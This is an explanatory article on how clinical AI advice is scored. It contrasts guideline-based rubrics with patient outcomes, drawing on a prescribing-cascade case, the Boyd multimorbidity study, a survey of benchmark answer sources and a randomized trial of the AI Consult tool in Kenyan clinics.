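The physician's plan ranks last, although it was the only one of the three that dealt with the cascade. Giving more weight to the warning about diltiazem would move the plan ahead of OpenEvidence. But no set of weights could move it ahead of ChatGPT for Clinicians, because that system's answer met every criterion, even without identifying diltiazem as the cause of the swelling. The answer did include a warning against raising the diuretic aggressively in an unsteady patient with low potassium, and a suggestion to simplify her tablets. The answer from a third system, ChatGPT for Healthcare, included a suggestion to increase furosemide temporarily.

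The physician's plan may not be the ideal standard for scoring either. Spironolactone and SGLT2 inhibitors reduce hospital stays and deaths in this kind of heart failure, so leaving them out could have harmed her later. Aspirin also does not adequately prevent strokes in atrial fibrillation. The response from ChatGPT for Clinicians included this point, but the physician's plan, as Kaul and Khurshid summarize it, does not address it. Because her team changed several drugs, nobody can tell how much each change contributed to her improvement.

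Even the reduction in furosemide is less clear-cut than the comparison suggests. *PACE Case*, from the pharmacy company anew health, describes what appears to be the same patient. In that account, the prescriber first replaced diltiazem with amlodipine, which can also cause swelling, and planned to adjust furosemide according to the patient's response. A good rubric would therefore reward stopping the likely cause, watching the swelling, and then reconsidering the diuretic, in that order, which a checklist of drugs can't capture.

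Prescribing cascades like this one are not especially rare. Medicine Today summarizes a Canadian study of about 40,000 older adults who had started a calcium channel blocker, the drug class that includes diltiazem. About 5 percent received a new diuretic within 90 days, and they were more likely than similar patients to need emergency or hospital care (hazard ratio 1.21). Some may have needed the diuretic for another reason, and the study excluded people with heart failure, so it doesn't show how often this woman's problem occurs.

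Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines don't address such cascades because the right treatment depends on the order in which earlier drugs were added. Official advice is starting to cover the problem. The American Heart Association's *Deprescribing in Patients With Cardiovascular Disease Experiencing Polypharmacy* (2026) lists prescribing cascades among the reasons to reassess a patient's drugs. But a rubric based only on the heart failure guideline would leave this advice out.

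### When the reference text leaves out the answer

Kaul and Khurshid also tested what happens when a model treats drug labels as the truth. Regulators approve these labels, and some developers have used them to write and check benchmark questions. A label describes the uses for which a company may market a drug, so it leaves out other uses that may work.

Their question came from a published report about a 28-year-old woman with nine hospital admissions in a year for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. She carried one altered copy of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. The researchers took "effective, with low certainty" as the correct answer and gave Gemini different documents:

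1. With only the drug label, Gemini endorsed the answer "ineffective".
2. With the label and the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty".
3. With both documents and an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from heavy drinking, it chose "ineffective".

The third result suggests that Gemini could reason about who might benefit once it had the relevant evidence, rather than simply repeating the case report. The reference text therefore caused the error. Newer Gemini models made the same mistake. However, the experiment's design favours the argument, because the added document described the very patient in the question. One recovery is also weak evidence that ivacaftor works, hence the words "low certainty".

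Another of their examples shows that an answer can cite a guideline without following it. OpenEvidence recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man based on a passage in the 2018 US cholesterol guideline that applies only from age 40. It also ignored a blood test that many researchers consider a better measure of his risk than the one in its answer. Kaul and Khurshid don't dispute the recommendation itself, so a judge model that checked only that would have missed both problems.

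### One patient, five guidelines

The treatment of the woman on diltiazem conflicted with one guideline's list of drugs. For patients with several diseases, guidelines that are each reasonable alone can also be unreasonable in combination. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) examined this problem using a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease), all of moderate severity.

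The researchers combined the recommendations for all five diseases. They kept the plan as simple and cheap as they could, by choosing generic drugs with few daily doses and using one drug for two diseases where possible. The woman would still have needed:

- 12 drugs, in 19 doses a day at five different times, plus a weekly tablet for her bones
- 14 activities other than taking drugs, such as exercise and diet
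- $406 a month for the drugs, at 2005 prices and without insurance

Some of the recommendations in this case also worked against each other. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* notes that anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis can raise blood pressure, and that hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic for high blood pressure, can raise blood sugar. If the woman also had nerve damage in her feet, the osteoporosis guideline would recommend weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline would caution that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it.

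Boyd and colleagues reviewed guidelines for nine common diseases, and none of them discussed the total burden of treatment on patients or their caregivers. Only the diabetes guideline compared a patient's life expectancy with the time a treatment takes to work. Yet in 1999, 21 percent of Medicare patients aged 65 or older had at least five chronic conditions.

Because the patient was imaginary, the exercise measures the burden of following every guideline but not any harm from doing so. A real woman on this plan might have done well or given up on half of it. Either way, an evaluator who turned all five guidelines into one rubric would give full marks only to the 12-drug plan and take points from a doctor who dropped three drugs to make the rest manageable. Boyd and colleagues made the same objection to paying doctors for following guidelines.

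According to *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, several guidelines now address patients with multiple diseases, although panels struggle to give useful advice when there are thousands of possible combinations. *Medication Management in Patients With Polypharmacy in Primary Care* covers eight guidelines on managing patients who take many drugs. An evaluator could use these guidelines to reward a model for removing drugs as well as adding them.

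### From one case to a rate

One clear counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that the answer closest to the guideline is always best for the patient. A single case can also show why the scoring failed, for example because the rubric had no item on what was causing the patient's swollen legs.

A collection of counterexamples can't show how often guidelines fail, because it doesn't count all the patients to whom the guidelines apply. Doctors tend to publish cases that are unusual and end well, and Kaul and Khurshid looked for cases in which published evidence contradicted the official text. They needed such cases to show that the method is unsound. But even if a guideline suited 999 patients in 1,000, a determined search could still turn up dozens of failures.

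To estimate how often a guideline's answer doesn't suit the patient, researchers would have to study consecutive patients. They could ask specialists with full access to each record whether the answer suited the patient, then follow what happened. If they found no failures in 300 patients, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent. The specialists' judgments would still be opinions, so the researchers would eventually need to check them against patient outcomes.

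### How few evaluations use outcomes

At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kaul and Khurshid presented their case for using patient outcomes. They took the 789 treatment-related evaluations they examined from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Gemini 3 Flash sorted the 789 by title and abstract, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand. They also identified 180 treatment-focused evaluations that other developers could reuse as automatic benchmarks.

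| Source of the correct answer | All 789 evaluations | The 180 reusable treatment benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 303 (38%) | 98 (54%) |
| Human opinion | 399 (51%) | 58 (32%) |
| Patient outcomes in records | 47 (6%) | 16 (9%) |
| Patient outcomes in randomized trials | 4 (1%) | 0 |
| Drug labels | 4 (1%) | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 32 (4%) | 8 (4%) |

Guidelines are more common in the reusable benchmarks, probably because an evaluator can turn a written recommendation into an automatic answer key. Scoring by human opinion often requires someone to grade each new set of answers.

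Comparing the 16 benchmarks with all 4,609 evaluations exaggerates how rare they are, because most of the evaluations were about other things, such as diagnosis. A fairer comparison is 16 out of 180, or 9 percent. That is still low, and none of the 16 used results from randomized trials. Some evaluations may also have used outcomes without mentioning them in the title or abstract.

Training has a similar gap. Several large medical models learned from patient data such as notes and scans, but Kaul and Khurshid found no large language model trained on treatments paired with what later happened to the patients. Some smaller models have been, but they process sequences of coded medical events instead of language. Doctors, by contrast, spend years in hospitals watching how patients respond to treatment.

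### Training on records and testing on trials

Kaul and Khurshid would train models mainly on long-term patient records and insurance claims, then test whether the models can predict the results of completed randomized trials. One available dataset covers about 400,000 patients before, during and after intensive care. Clinicians would still judge qualities such as empathy.

An evaluator could test a model by asking it to predict the result of a clinical trial. For example, before the REDUCE-AMI trial of beta-blockers after a heart attack reported in 2024, an evaluator could have described its patients and asked a model how much the drug would change their risk of death or another heart attack. The drug made almost no difference in the trial. A model that had learned only from the guidelines would probably have predicted a clear benefit and scored badly. The test works only if the result is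 not in the model's training data, so evaluators would need trials that reported after that data ended.

One objection is that trials measure average effects in selected patients and can suffer from small numbers, dropouts or failed blinding. Kaul and Khurshid reply that a trial's design is known, so a model can learn to predict how its flaws affect the result. Researchers can also use data on individual participants to study subgroups, or run trials in which one patient alternates between treatments in random order. These replies support using trials to test knowledge of average effects, but they help less with the woman on diltiazem. Few trials enroll 87-year-olds with her combination of diseases and drugs, so even a model that predicted every heart failure trial correctly could miss her cascade.

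Patient records include people like her, but confounding can distort what they show about a treatment. Testing a model's predictions against trial results provides some protection. If surgery looks effective in the records only because surgeons choose healthier patients, a model that learned from those records should overestimate the benefit of surgery in a randomized trial. But this check isn't possible for treatments that have never had a trial, where guidelines are also least useful.

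Privacy is another concern, but Kaul and Khurshid point out that medical models already train on sensitive patient data. Because treatment effects are patterns across groups, developers can use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single patient's record has much influence on the result. The practical difficulties are a stronger objection. US law requires electronic records to use standard formats, but two hospitals can still record the same event in ways that mean different things. Kaul and Khurshid accept that the shift may take years.

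The most practical objection is that no hospital will use a system that departs from accepted standards of care. Kaul and Khurshid answer that medicine is full of uncertainty and controversy, and that AI should help to resolve it instead of passing it on. They want AI eventually to help write guidelines. That is a reasonable research goal, but hospitals also need a way to handle disagreements between a model and a guideline today. A developer could use patient outcomes to choose among the options that guidelines allow, and send any advice outside the guidelines to a specialist. This would have been enough in the case of the woman on diltiazem, because guidelines already supported stopping the drug.

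### An AI tool in Kenyan clinics

Trials can also test the AI advice itself. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those without it.

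Those results depend on physicians' opinions of the care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then followed patients in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The officers treated 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025.

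The tool used GPT-4o, with instructions to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines. It read the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The officers could ignore its advice. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. Treatment counted as a failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of family physicians decided which events qualified.

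| Measure | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' rating of the treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34), better with the tool |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Malaria drug given without a positive test | 6 of 30 (20%) | 7 of 29 (24%) | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |
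| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital stay | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favors the tool. This is possible because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the tool group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with either a small benefit or none.

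The trial also found no sign that the tool was dangerous, though it was too small to detect rare harms. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, and running the model cost about 4 cents. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial.

### Did better plans lead to better outcomes?

In its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, reports that the tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes. The headline mentions only the improved decisions.

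The reviewers may have been rating better notes as well as better care, because they judged 2,000 visits from the written record, and officers could copy the tool's suggestions into it. British family doctors' records became similarly unreliable once payments depended on them. The audits of prescribing, which come closer to measuring what patients received, found no clear improvement, but they covered few patients and could have missed a real change.

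The officers also often disregarded some or all of the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Advice that agrees with a guideline can't help a patient if the clinician doesn't act on it.

Finally, most patients were going to recover anyway. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, which is a large effect for a tool that only checks notes. If the tool improved treatment for one patient in ten and halved those patients' risk of failure, the overall failure rate would fall from 2.0 to 1.9 percent. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

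Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible defect. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If she had missed it, the infant might have seemed no worse 14 days later, and the trial would have recorded a success. Like the diltiazem case, this is a single case that someone noticed because it was striking, so it shows that the tool can help but not how often.

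The trial can't show whether higher guideline concordance goes with better patient outcomes, because it did not score concordance directly. The reviewers rated whether plans were appropriate, which may depend on much that no guideline covers. The trial also compared an AI tool with no AI tool, so even a clear benefit could have come from reminding clinicians to write fuller notes or think again, rather than from agreement with Kenyan guidelines.

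A direct test would give two groups of clinicians the same tool, running a model trained to agree with guidelines in one group and a model without that training in the other. Researchers would measure concordance and patient outcomes in each group. Choosing patients for whom bad outcomes are common would also help. If 20 percent of a group of heart failure patients would normally return to hospital within a few months, a trial could detect a fall to 16 percent with about 1,450 patients in each group, or somewhat more because each clinician would treat many of them.
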